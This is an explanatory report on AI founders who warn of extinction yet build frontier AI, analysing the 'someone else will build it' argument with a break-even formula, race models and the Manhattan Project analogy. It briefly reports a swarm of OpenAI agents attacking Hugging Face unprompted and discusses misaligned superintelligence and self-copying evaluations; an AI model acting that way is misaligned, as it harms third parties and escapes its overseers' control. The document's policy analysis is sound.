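# AI founders who warn of extinction and build the technology, and the use of "doomer" to dismiss safety concerns

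## Background: the companies, their warnings and the word "doomer"

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include the chief executives of three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three labs have continued to build more capable models since then.

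CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at the launch. Many did not run AI companies, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. Meyer noted in the Fortune article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) that Elon Musk's name was also missing. Two months earlier, Musk had signed a longer letter that called for a six-month halt to training the most advanced systems. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement did not call for a pause. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, explained that a longer statement would have given people small details to object to.

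Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are building the technology they signed a warning about. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, called this a "brain-stretching paradox". The people who profess the most worry about AI are among the most determined to create it, and they justify this by saying they alone can keep it from endangering the world. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, told the reporters that he saw no contradiction, because the benefits are huge and the aim is "to mitigate the downsides". That would be an ordinary argument for a car or a drug, but it is a stranger one when the downside is everybody's death. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI opened, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

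### The basic concepts

*Extinction risk* is the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Writers tend to use *existential risk* when they also include futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ between companies. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) looked ahead to "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". Metz and colleagues describe the aim of DeepMind's founders as a machine that could do anything the brain could do, which is a more demanding standard. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some of these firms openly aim to build it. In June 2025 Altman described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company" (quoted by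 the campaign group ControlAI).

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and the usual argument for extinction starts from its failure. If engineers build a system that can out-think them, and its goals differ somewhat from theirs, it could harm people without hating them, simply because they are in its way and too weak to stop it. In 2019 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared this to how humans treat animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who has pressed this case for more than two decades, adds that engineers have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a failure with a system that capable would leave nobody to learn from it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post that Axios reproduced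 in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These numbers are hard to compare or average because people attach them to different events. In ControlAI's collection, Amodei gives 10 to 25 per cent in October 2023 for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could leave most people alive. When a senator asked Musk in March 2025 about killer robots annihilating humanity, he said 20 per cent, "maybe 10%", within five to ten years. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, was asked in 2011 about extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

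*Doomer* is a mostly pejorative word for someone who thinks AI may cause extinction. It covers people who want opposite things. In the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres applies it to Yudkowsky, who would shut down the largest data centres, and to the fears of Altman, Amodei and Musk, whose companies depend on those data centres. *Accelerationists*, some of whom go by "e/acc", want AI developed as fast as possible and expect it to bring something close to utopia.

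### Five companies in fourteen years

Anthropic was founded to be a safer alternative to OpenAI, and OpenAI was founded partly to be a safer alternative to DeepMind. DeepMind did not start that way.

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when few people took AGI seriously and there was no established AGI company for them to improve on. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) wrote up, Hassabis recalled telling investors that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". In 2011, Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had created. By Metz and colleagues' account, all three founders believed that understanding the risks made them uniquely placed to protect the world. When Google and Facebook came to buy the company, the founders asked for a ban on military use and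 an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them a bigger payout but refused the conditions. They sold to Google, which had offered $650 million, and so apparently gave up some money for the sake of safety.

OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They named no rival, but Metz and colleagues trace a rivalry with Google to Musk's birthday party that July, where he and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued over whether machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist" for siding with humans. Musk was also angry that Google had bought DeepMind, in which he had invested, and he set out to build his own lab. The founders' private emails provide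 evidence about how much of the rivalry came from fear of Google and how much from ambition.

In the copy of OpenAI's announcement that Conn posted on the day in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), the founders want AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase from OpenAI's website a day later. On OpenAI's present page, the phrase ends at "as possible", without "safely". Someone may just have tidied an awkward sentence, but the original said little else about safety, apart from a remark that human-level AI could do damage that was hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly".

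Anthropic, founded in 2021, comes closest to the neat story. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's work on large language models and disliked the commercial direction that its deal with Microsoft implied. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine colleagues; Metz and colleagues put the group at about 15. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company", language that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had used at the start. But in that first announcement Amodei also promised investors research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

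Musk founded xAI in 2023, four months after he signed the letter asking everyone to pause. Torres describes its aim as an AGI that uncovers truths about the universe by avoiding political correctness. This suggests that Musk's main complaint about existing labs was bias, with extinction a lesser concern, but Torres is a hostile critic and the description is weak evidence of Musk's own view. Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, now appear with their xAI titles on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. Musk had not announced the company in May 2023, so either they signed later or the Center updated their titles.

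Sutskever, who signed the Statement as OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Its founders named it for both the safety they promise and the superintelligence they aim to build.

Personal distrust is at least as visible in this sequence as technical disagreement about safety. Musk did not trust Page with AGI, and Amodei did not trust Altman. Altman told the Times that "there is disagreement, mistrust, egos".

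### Worried investors and an introduction

Some of the early money came from people who feared the technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told a conference in Copenhagen in August 2011 that an AI superior to humans would wipe them out; Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) recorded the talk the next day. Torres dates Tallinn's investment in DeepMind to the same year. Tallinn says that he took no part in the company's first funding round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent. He called the sentence *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* "moderately misleading", and people who describe him as one of DeepMind's original backers also overstate his role.

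Tallinn had a much larger role in funding Anthropic. He led its first round of $124 million, contributing $25 million according to Torres, and joined the next round, which Anthropic says was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In April 2023 Tallinn called the competition between labs "a suicide race". Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic's first round, has been more open than most about changing his mind. He wrote in 2024 that he had at first expected AI to go safely and had "even helped to build it faster". Worried investors can have reasons other than profit. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk invested in DeepMind to be closer to the creation of a technology that had just begun to frighten him.

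Accounts differ on Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's funding. Metz and colleagues state that he introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm then put in £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. According to Torres, Hassabis spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded with Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil, then went to Thiel's house and came away with $1.85 million. Millicosm's *Book Review*, on a recent book about Hassabis, describes Legg as the link between Hassabis and Yudkowsky's circle. Altman has written that Yudkowsky "helped DeepMind get funding" when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, though Altman was partly teasing him.

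These versions disagree about the sum and the setting, but they can all be right that Yudkowsky, or an event he had helped to create, connected Hassabis with Thiel. Torres suggests that DeepMind might never have got started without the summit, which seems too strong. Hassabis told the Times that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel, and someone that determined might well have found another way.

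### Three explanations

The simplest explanation of the founders' position is that they sincerely believe the danger is real, expect someone to build the technology whatever they do, and conclude that careful people should lead its development. Some insiders insist that the fear is sincere. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. He added that executives soften their language for the press and voice more fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, agreed and said that worry generally rises with seniority. Coxon's resignation is evidence of his own belief, since he would be unlikely to resign unless he meant what he said, but his account of his superiors' beliefs is hearsay. Axios urged readers to take the warnings seriously but called them impossible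 to validate.

Critics usually explain the warnings as *strategic rhetoric*, meaning that the founders warn because it benefits their companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and frightened legislators may write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture. Axios reports critics making both charges against Anthropic and OpenAI. Meyer made a related point on the day the Statement came out, writing that it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" and binds its signatories to nothing. That spring, Altman criticised the letter that called for a pause and signed the one that didn't. His choices fit strategic rhetoric and sincere belief equally well, since someone who thinks that careless rivals will overtake any careful lab that stops has an honest reason to refuse a pause.

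The early dates of these warnings are some evidence that they were not purely strategic. In 2011 Legg had no chatbot to advertise and no AI bill to influence, and Altman wrote his warning before OpenAI existed. The dates are not conclusive, because alarm can also help a founder attract donors and recruits.

*Motivated reasoning* means checking the arguments for a conclusion one wants less strictly than the arguments against it, without necessarily lying. A founder's fear of AI might be entirely sound, while the next thought, "so it had better be me", gets less scrutiny because building AI offers money, fame and some of the most interesting work in the world. Torres makes a related observation, that many people in these circles consider themselves unusually rational and hence the best group to build AGI. Motivated reasoning would produce a series of companies whose founders each distrust the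 last lab and trust themselves, but the same pattern would appear if the last lab really did deserve distrust.

The three explanations can hold together, partly because they answer different questions. One concerns what a founder believes about the danger, another why he talks about it, another why he thinks he should be the builder. Altman could fear extinction, notice that the fear is good for business, and overrate his own reliability, all at once. They do lead to different expectations, though, for each kind of evidence:

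| Evidence | Sincere belief | Strategic rhetoric | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and models of races | The case for building holds on assumptions a careful person could accept | The case only has to persuade | The case leans on a flattering assumption, that the founder's own lab is the careful one |
| Private emails and court records | As much fear as in public, and from early on | Less fear than in public, more talk of what warnings achieve | As much fear, mixed with reasons why the writer must be in charge |
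| Public statements | Much the same to every audience, investors included | Louder around funding rounds and bills | Steady on the danger, shifting on why building is justified |
| Company conduct | Delays and lost revenue when the danger grows | No sacrifice that does not pay | Sacrifices that stop short of losing the lead |
| Surveys and experiments | People with no stake in the labs share the worry | Warnings make audiences trust or value the company more | People with a stake judge the builders more kindly than others do |

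Private records are the best evidence of whether founders' warnings are strategic, since founders who don't believe their own warnings have little reason to repeat them to friends. It is harder to tell sincere belief from motivated reasoning, because founders mean what they say in both cases. The best test is probably whether they stop when a premise of their argument for building the technology fails, for instance when a rival turns out to be just as careful or offers to slow down too. Finding a new reason to carry on would suggest motivated reasoning.

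## The argument for building a technology one fears

Founders who build AI despite fearing it usually argue that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, so the world is safer if a careful group builds it first or stays at the front. This *counterfactual argument* has five premises.

1. Other people will build advanced AI whether or not this group does.
2. The builder's care makes a large difference to how dangerous the result is.
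3. This group is more careful than whoever would otherwise be in its place.
4. Being at the front buys influence: access to the most capable models for safety research, a hand in the industry's norms, and a voice in policy.
5. The group's entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two years after the company's founding, is the closest thing to a full statement of the argument. Amodei's 2026 essays cover much of what it leaves out.

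### Where the founders state each premise

The founders more often assert that AI is coming than give reasons to believe it. *Core views* only implies it, by saying that Anthropic would have preferred a transition that took centuries but has to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is blunter and calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei rules out doing very much and says "flat out" that others will go ahead regardless. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers.

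Altman told a reporter in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Altman had made a fuller version of this argument to Musk in a private email in 2015. Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was coming whatever he did, which left him the choice of being "a spectator or a participant". The quotation appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If AI is coming regardless, as Musk says, staying out achieves little, but it doesn't follow that joining helps.

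On the second premise, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says that whether criminals can misuse a system depends on its safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that he has to assert it because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. That seems right. Careful training plainly makes today's systems safer, but saying it would make a superintelligence safe is a further claim.

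The third premise is awkward to state because it amounts to "we are better than the others". *Core views* says only that frontier safety research needs an institution that can work with large models and put safety first. Amodei makes the comparison directly in his November essay, where he says that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company.

*Core views* says more about influence, and especially about access to frontier models. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback based on written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work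 on them will produce convincing evidence of the danger. A footnote adds that renting another company's model isn't enough, because researchers need to build a model in-house to study its inner workings or retrain it.

Without that footnote, the same reasons would justify only an outside institute with good access, not a new competitor. Amodei's own proposals of September 2026 weaken the footnote's claim. He wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models and training processes. These evaluators still couldn't run their own frontier training experiments, but they could do a fair part of the research that *Core views* says requires a frontier lab.

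The influence on other companies comes through what Amodei calls a *race to the top*, in which a company adopts a responsible practice, gains recruits or customers because of it, and so gives its rivals a selfish reason to copy it. For example, when a candidate picks Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. This mechanism is plausible and takes little effort, but it works best for practices that recruits can see and care about. It may do little for safety work that outsiders can't see or that delays a company by months.

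*Core views* admits a "difficult trade-off" over speeding up the race. Too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, but too much ambition would accelerate what they fear. As precautions, Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish research that only makes models more capable, and that it kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research until the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that they wouldn't push the frontier, then releasing models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that they themselves described as advancing it. By November 2026 Amodei was calling it a "real tension" that the race to the top works better for the leading company but "being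 ahead also accelerates the field".

Matuschak, in reading notes headed *Anthropic*, points out two gaps in *Core views*. It doesn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders and staff, which all push towards acceleration, and it doesn't explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. The race to the top answers the second complaint. The first is harder to answer because the people who have to judge whether the premises hold are subject to those incentives.

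### Winning the race or changing it

People often conflate two arguments for building a technology one fears. One, which Goedecke sets out sympathetically in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, is about winning the race to build it. Many researchers expect that the first AI able to improve itself will quickly surpass all others, and that whoever controls it could stop anyone else from building another. If so, there are "no draws", and someone who thinks they can build a safe superintelligence may be obliged to try to do so before someone else builds an unsafe one.

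The other argument is that a company building the technology can change how everyone else builds it. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and distinguishes it from hurrying to finish a safe system before a rival finishes a dangerous one. He says it works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz uses that concession against him. Mowshowitz argues that by leading, Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is hard to defend if it could do some of the good from second place. He also thinks Anthropic's "top" is "woefully inadequate" for what is coming, in which case rivals that copied it perfectly would still be unsafe.

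Amodei still makes a form of the argument for winning, but he applies it to countries instead of companies. He writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

### A break-even calculation

The calculation below shows how much the conclusion depends on the size of each effect. The formula and figures are original to this report, and the inputs are illustrative guesses.

Suppose that rivals' AI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and a new, more careful company's AI does so with probability *q*. The newcomer wins the race with probability *w*, meaning that its system is the one that settles how things go. By entering, it also raises the rivals' risk by *d*, because they hurry. If the newcomer stays out, the risk is simply *p*. If it enters:

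total risk = *wq* + (1 − *w*)(*p* + *d*)

Entry lowers the total only if this is less than *p*, which rearranges to:

*d* < *w*(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *w*)

The numerator is the benefit of the careful company winning, multiplied by its chance of winning. The denominator is the chance that a rival wins, because the rivals' extra haste does damage only in that case.

If *p* = 20%, *q* = 10% and *w* = 25%, the limit on *d* is 0.25 × 0.10 / 0.75, or about 3.3 percentage points. The newcomer's entry therefore makes the world slightly safer if it raises the rivals' risk from 20 to 22 per cent, but more dangerous if it raises that risk to 24 per cent, even though the newcomer is twice as safe as its rivals.

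In the next table, *p* stays at 20 per cent and the other values vary. The last two columns show the total risk, which would be 20 per cent if the newcomer stayed out.

| Newcomer's risk (*q*) | Chance of winning (*w*) | Limit on *d* | Total risk if *d* = +2 points | Total risk if *d* = −2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 3.3 points | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| 15% | 25% | 1.7 points | 20.3% | 17.3% |
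| 10% | 10% | 1.1 points | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 10.0 points | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 25% | −1.7 points | 22.8% | 19.8% |

With *d* at 2 points, entry helps if the newcomer's risk is 10 per cent and does harm if it is 15 per cent. Nobody can estimate these quantities to within five points, so an honest founder could do this sum with numbers that seem reasonable and get either answer. Amodei's own estimate of the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, 10 to 25 per cent, spans 15 points.

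A negative *d* represents the race to the top, in which rivals copy enough good practice to outweigh the extra haste. A newcomer with no chance of winning would still cut the total from 20 to 18 per cent if it made its rivals two points safer. Even the company in the last row, which is more dangerous than its rivals, lowers the total a little. So Amodei's version of the argument can hold despite considerable doubt about whether Anthropic will win, or even whether it is especially careful, provided that its net effect on other labs is good.

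Whether rivals did copy Anthropic's practices is a question about the companies' conduct, and what *d* should be when every lab can choose its own speed is one for formal models of races. But founders estimating *d* are tempted to count only the effects they can see. Everyone can see a rival adopt a safety policy, but if a rival moves six months faster than it otherwise would have, nobody sees the slower schedule it gave up. Founders who count only visible effects will therefore tend to think *d* is negative.

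### If I don't, someone else will

The calculation above assumes that somebody will build the technology whether or not the newcomer joins the race. Suppose instead that somebody will certainly build it if the newcomer joins, but that there is a one-in-eight chance nobody will if the newcomer stays out. The risk if it stays out then falls to 17.5 per cent (seven-eighths of 20). That equals the risk if it joins without accelerating the race, so the benefit of its being twice as careful disappears.

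The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this type in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a hundred villagers, and each bandit eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover argued that people are responsible for their share of a harm even when that share is too small to notice.

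*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an AI researcher who reasons much as the bandits do. The researcher thinks that OpenAI will probably destroy the world with or without their help, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down, so they might as well take the salary. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explains only part of what goes on in the labs, but they report that some people there openly say the race can't be stopped, so they may as well join in and have fun.

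"Someone else will do it" is a different excuse from "my share is tiny", because it claims that the full harm would happen anyway. Glover discussed a principle he took from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. On that view, the founders should refuse even if refusing changes nothing. They have a good reply, which is that they make things better, so refusing would protect their own conscience but leave everyone else worse off. In the first case in the table, with no acceleration, entry cuts the risk by 2.5 percentage points. Across eight billion people, that is an expected 200 million lives saved. If the premises were true, it would be hard to argue that avoiding personal complicity mattered more than those lives.

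Believing that powerful AI is inevitable may help to make it so. Each lab cites the others as its reason for continuing, and they cite it in turn. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a January essay, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", yet in the same essay he called the arrival of powerful AI inevitable. He doesn't explain why only the first belief would be self-fulfilling.

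Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations shape what companies find it worthwhile to build. The events of autumn 2026 are mixed evidence for this claim. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed slowing down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's side dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook". By November the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. It seems that the pace of AI is more open to negotiation than the founders used to suggest, but that no company can negotiate it alone.

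This last point is the defenders' best answer. Their argument only requires the technology to be inevitable in the sense that no single company could prevent it, and one lab closing in 2023 would probably not have persuaded the others to follow. The reply is sound, but it implies that founders who believe nobody can stop alone should be working hard for an agreement to stop or slow down together. Yudkowsky and Soares complained in 2025 that lab leaders had not even raised the idea of a treaty. Amodei has since made coordination with China the third step of his plan, though he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

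He gives the danger of a Chinese lead as one reason. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claimed danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination, when so much also depends on factories, energy and alliances. China also matters to the third premise, because a lab's replacement might be a Chinese company or another American one, and the claim "we are more careful" might hold against only one of them.

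### Every lab can think it is the careful one

Founders who start a lab because they distrust an earlier one are betting that their own lab will run less risk than the others. If four labs each believe that they run half the risk of the others, at least three are wrong.

Even honest founders can be expected to overrate their own care, because of a selection effect. Suppose twenty equally careful groups each make a sincere but imprecise guess at how safe they would be, and only those that guess high found companies. Every founder would then overrate their own care, even though the twenty guesses were accurate on average. Yudkowsky and Soares, who spoke to many of the future lab leaders beforehand, go further. They say that the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did had found some way to convince themselves it would be fine. Yudkowsky and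 Soares are opponents of the labs, and their claim nearly defines understanding the threat as agreeing with them, but the selection effect doesn't depend on their being right about the danger.

A defender can answer that some labs are more careful than others, but the argument leaves founders to judge their own labs. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders who check that a company keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents, is a serious attempt to provide an independent judge. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, finds this too weak. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are effective because the government can impose penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei's concern has not led Anthropic to delay its stock-market flotation.

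### When the argument would tell a lab to stop

*Core views* divides the future into three scenarios. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, safety is "essentially unsolvable" and people must not build very advanced AI. Anthropic says that its role in a pessimistic scenario would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm, and that it should act as though it may be in one until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that if the company ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop".

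These are real commitments, and most companies make nothing like them. But neither text specifies how much evidence would be enough or who would decide, and *Core views* warns that the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot". It is also unclear what the company would do if it sounded the alarm and nobody listened. Rivals would continue, the danger would be greater than ever, and a careful lab would seem even more necessary.

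The formula has the same defect. The limit on *d* depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, so raising both by 30 points changes nothing. The limit is the same for a lab with a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whose rivals have a 50 per cent chance as it is for a lab with a 10 per cent chance whose rivals have 20. If nobody's care makes any difference, the gap closes, the limit falls to zero and any acceleration counts against building. A lab would therefore have to conclude that its own safety work was useless before this argument gave it a reason to stop, and few organisations are good at reaching that conclusion about themselves.

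One way to repair the argument is to add a ceiling on the risk itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people name their *Faust parameter*, the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for AI's benefits, and he put his own at 2 per cent. In the first case in the table, entry lowers the total risk, but it is still more than eight times what Aaronson would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that bridge engineers are stricter, generally aiming for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Häggström warns about applying even a low ceiling to one release at a time. If every new model carries an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of survival drops below half at the thirty-fifth release.

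A founder can reply that a limit on acceptable risk is no use to someone who can't enforce it on others. If the risk is 20 per cent without the founder and 17.5 per cent with them, walking away because both are above 2 per cent leaves the world at 20. Stopping also gets harder for a lab at the front, because its customers and staff may go to less careful rivals. This is a decent argument for slowing down with others instead of quitting alone, which is roughly Amodei's position now. In January he wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By September he believed the industry must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

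That is a change of mind in response to evidence, which the sincere-belief explanation predicts, but its timing is less reassuring. Amodei maintains that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because models were then too weak to teach researchers much, and he likens studying them to studying human psychology with bacteria. He may well be right about the science. But waiting to slow down until models are worth studying means slowing down only when they are nearly dangerous, and it depends on somebody noticing the right moment.

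### Risk without consent

Häggström's paper opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a lifting bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody knew the probability of disaster, and both the benefits and the number of lives at stake were far greater. Unlike the driver, Altman had not asked the people he would put at risk.

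Häggström doesn't think the medical standard of consent can simply be applied to all of humanity, though. If every person on Earth had a veto, no large project could ever go ahead. If not everyone has one, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it, which isn't consent. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, a weaker standard that would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who knew about it. He wrote that neither condition was met in 2025.

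The blogger Nicholas Decker objects that everyone imposes small risks of death on strangers. Drivers may hit someone, and anyone who goes out with a cold may pass on something worse. He concludes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that risking other people's lives isn't decisive by itself, and that the debate should be about the size of the risk. Häggström would agree that size matters, since he doesn't object to a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilisation. But he puts the present danger from AI well into double-digit percentages, so the comparison with driving doesn't help the labs much. People also share the roads on roughly equal terms, under laws they can vote to change, while a handful of companies impose the risk from AI on everyone else.

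Founders have two better replies. The first is that holding back also leads to deaths, and nobody consents to those either. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The second comes from the counterfactual argument. If AI is coming anyway, no option leaves the public free of risk, and people would surely agree to let a careful group reduce it. This reply depends on the newcomer lowering the risk, which the newcomer has judged for itself. A founder who relied on hypothetical consent would have good reason to seek actual consent through legislation and outside checks, and Amodei's recent essays call for both.

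### The Manhattan Project

Jecker and colleagues (2024) note that comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb became more common after the film *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023. The usual comparison concerns a risk taken on everyone's behalf. Before the first test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and judged this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and then called for more research. He dates the physicists' report to 1946, the year after the test, so its wording is only indirect evidence of how confident people were on the day.

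The Manhattan Project is a more instructive example of the counterfactual argument, because one of the argument's premises failed while the work was under way. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his. Late in 1944, at Los Alamos, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, and he left before the end of the year. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered the following May, and they tested the bomb ten weeks later.

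Rotblat wrote in 1985 that many of the others had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were afraid that leaving would damage their careers. Only the argument about saving lives is a moral one, and it isn't a foolish one, since the war was still killing people in large numbers. A new reason for carrying on can be a good reason, and one way to test it is to ask whether it would have been enough to start the work. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about AI researchers, who now say that China will build it if they don't, which "isn't what they said when OpenAI began".

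The atomic bomb also complicates the claim that someone else will always build the technology. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but its scientists were responding to the American one and had help from secrets that spies had taken out of Los Alamos.

Defenders of the labs can fairly say that the labs have received no news like Rotblat's in 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and Google is still competing to build advanced AI. The nearest equivalent would be a verified agreement to slow down, both among the leading labs and between the United States and China. In November 2026, Amodei was still trying to bring one about.

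## What models of technology races say about adding a careful competitor

In the break-even formula, the value of *d*, the extra risk a newcomer causes by hurrying its rivals, was a guess. Researchers try to derive effects like this one from formal models of races. They assume what each competitor wants, then work out how much safety each gives up when it expects the others to do the same. In most of these models, an extra competitor raises the risk, and a careful one must meet demanding conditions to lower it.

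### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model needs five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When it is high, a team gains little by dropping precautions.
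- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Only the winner builds an AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

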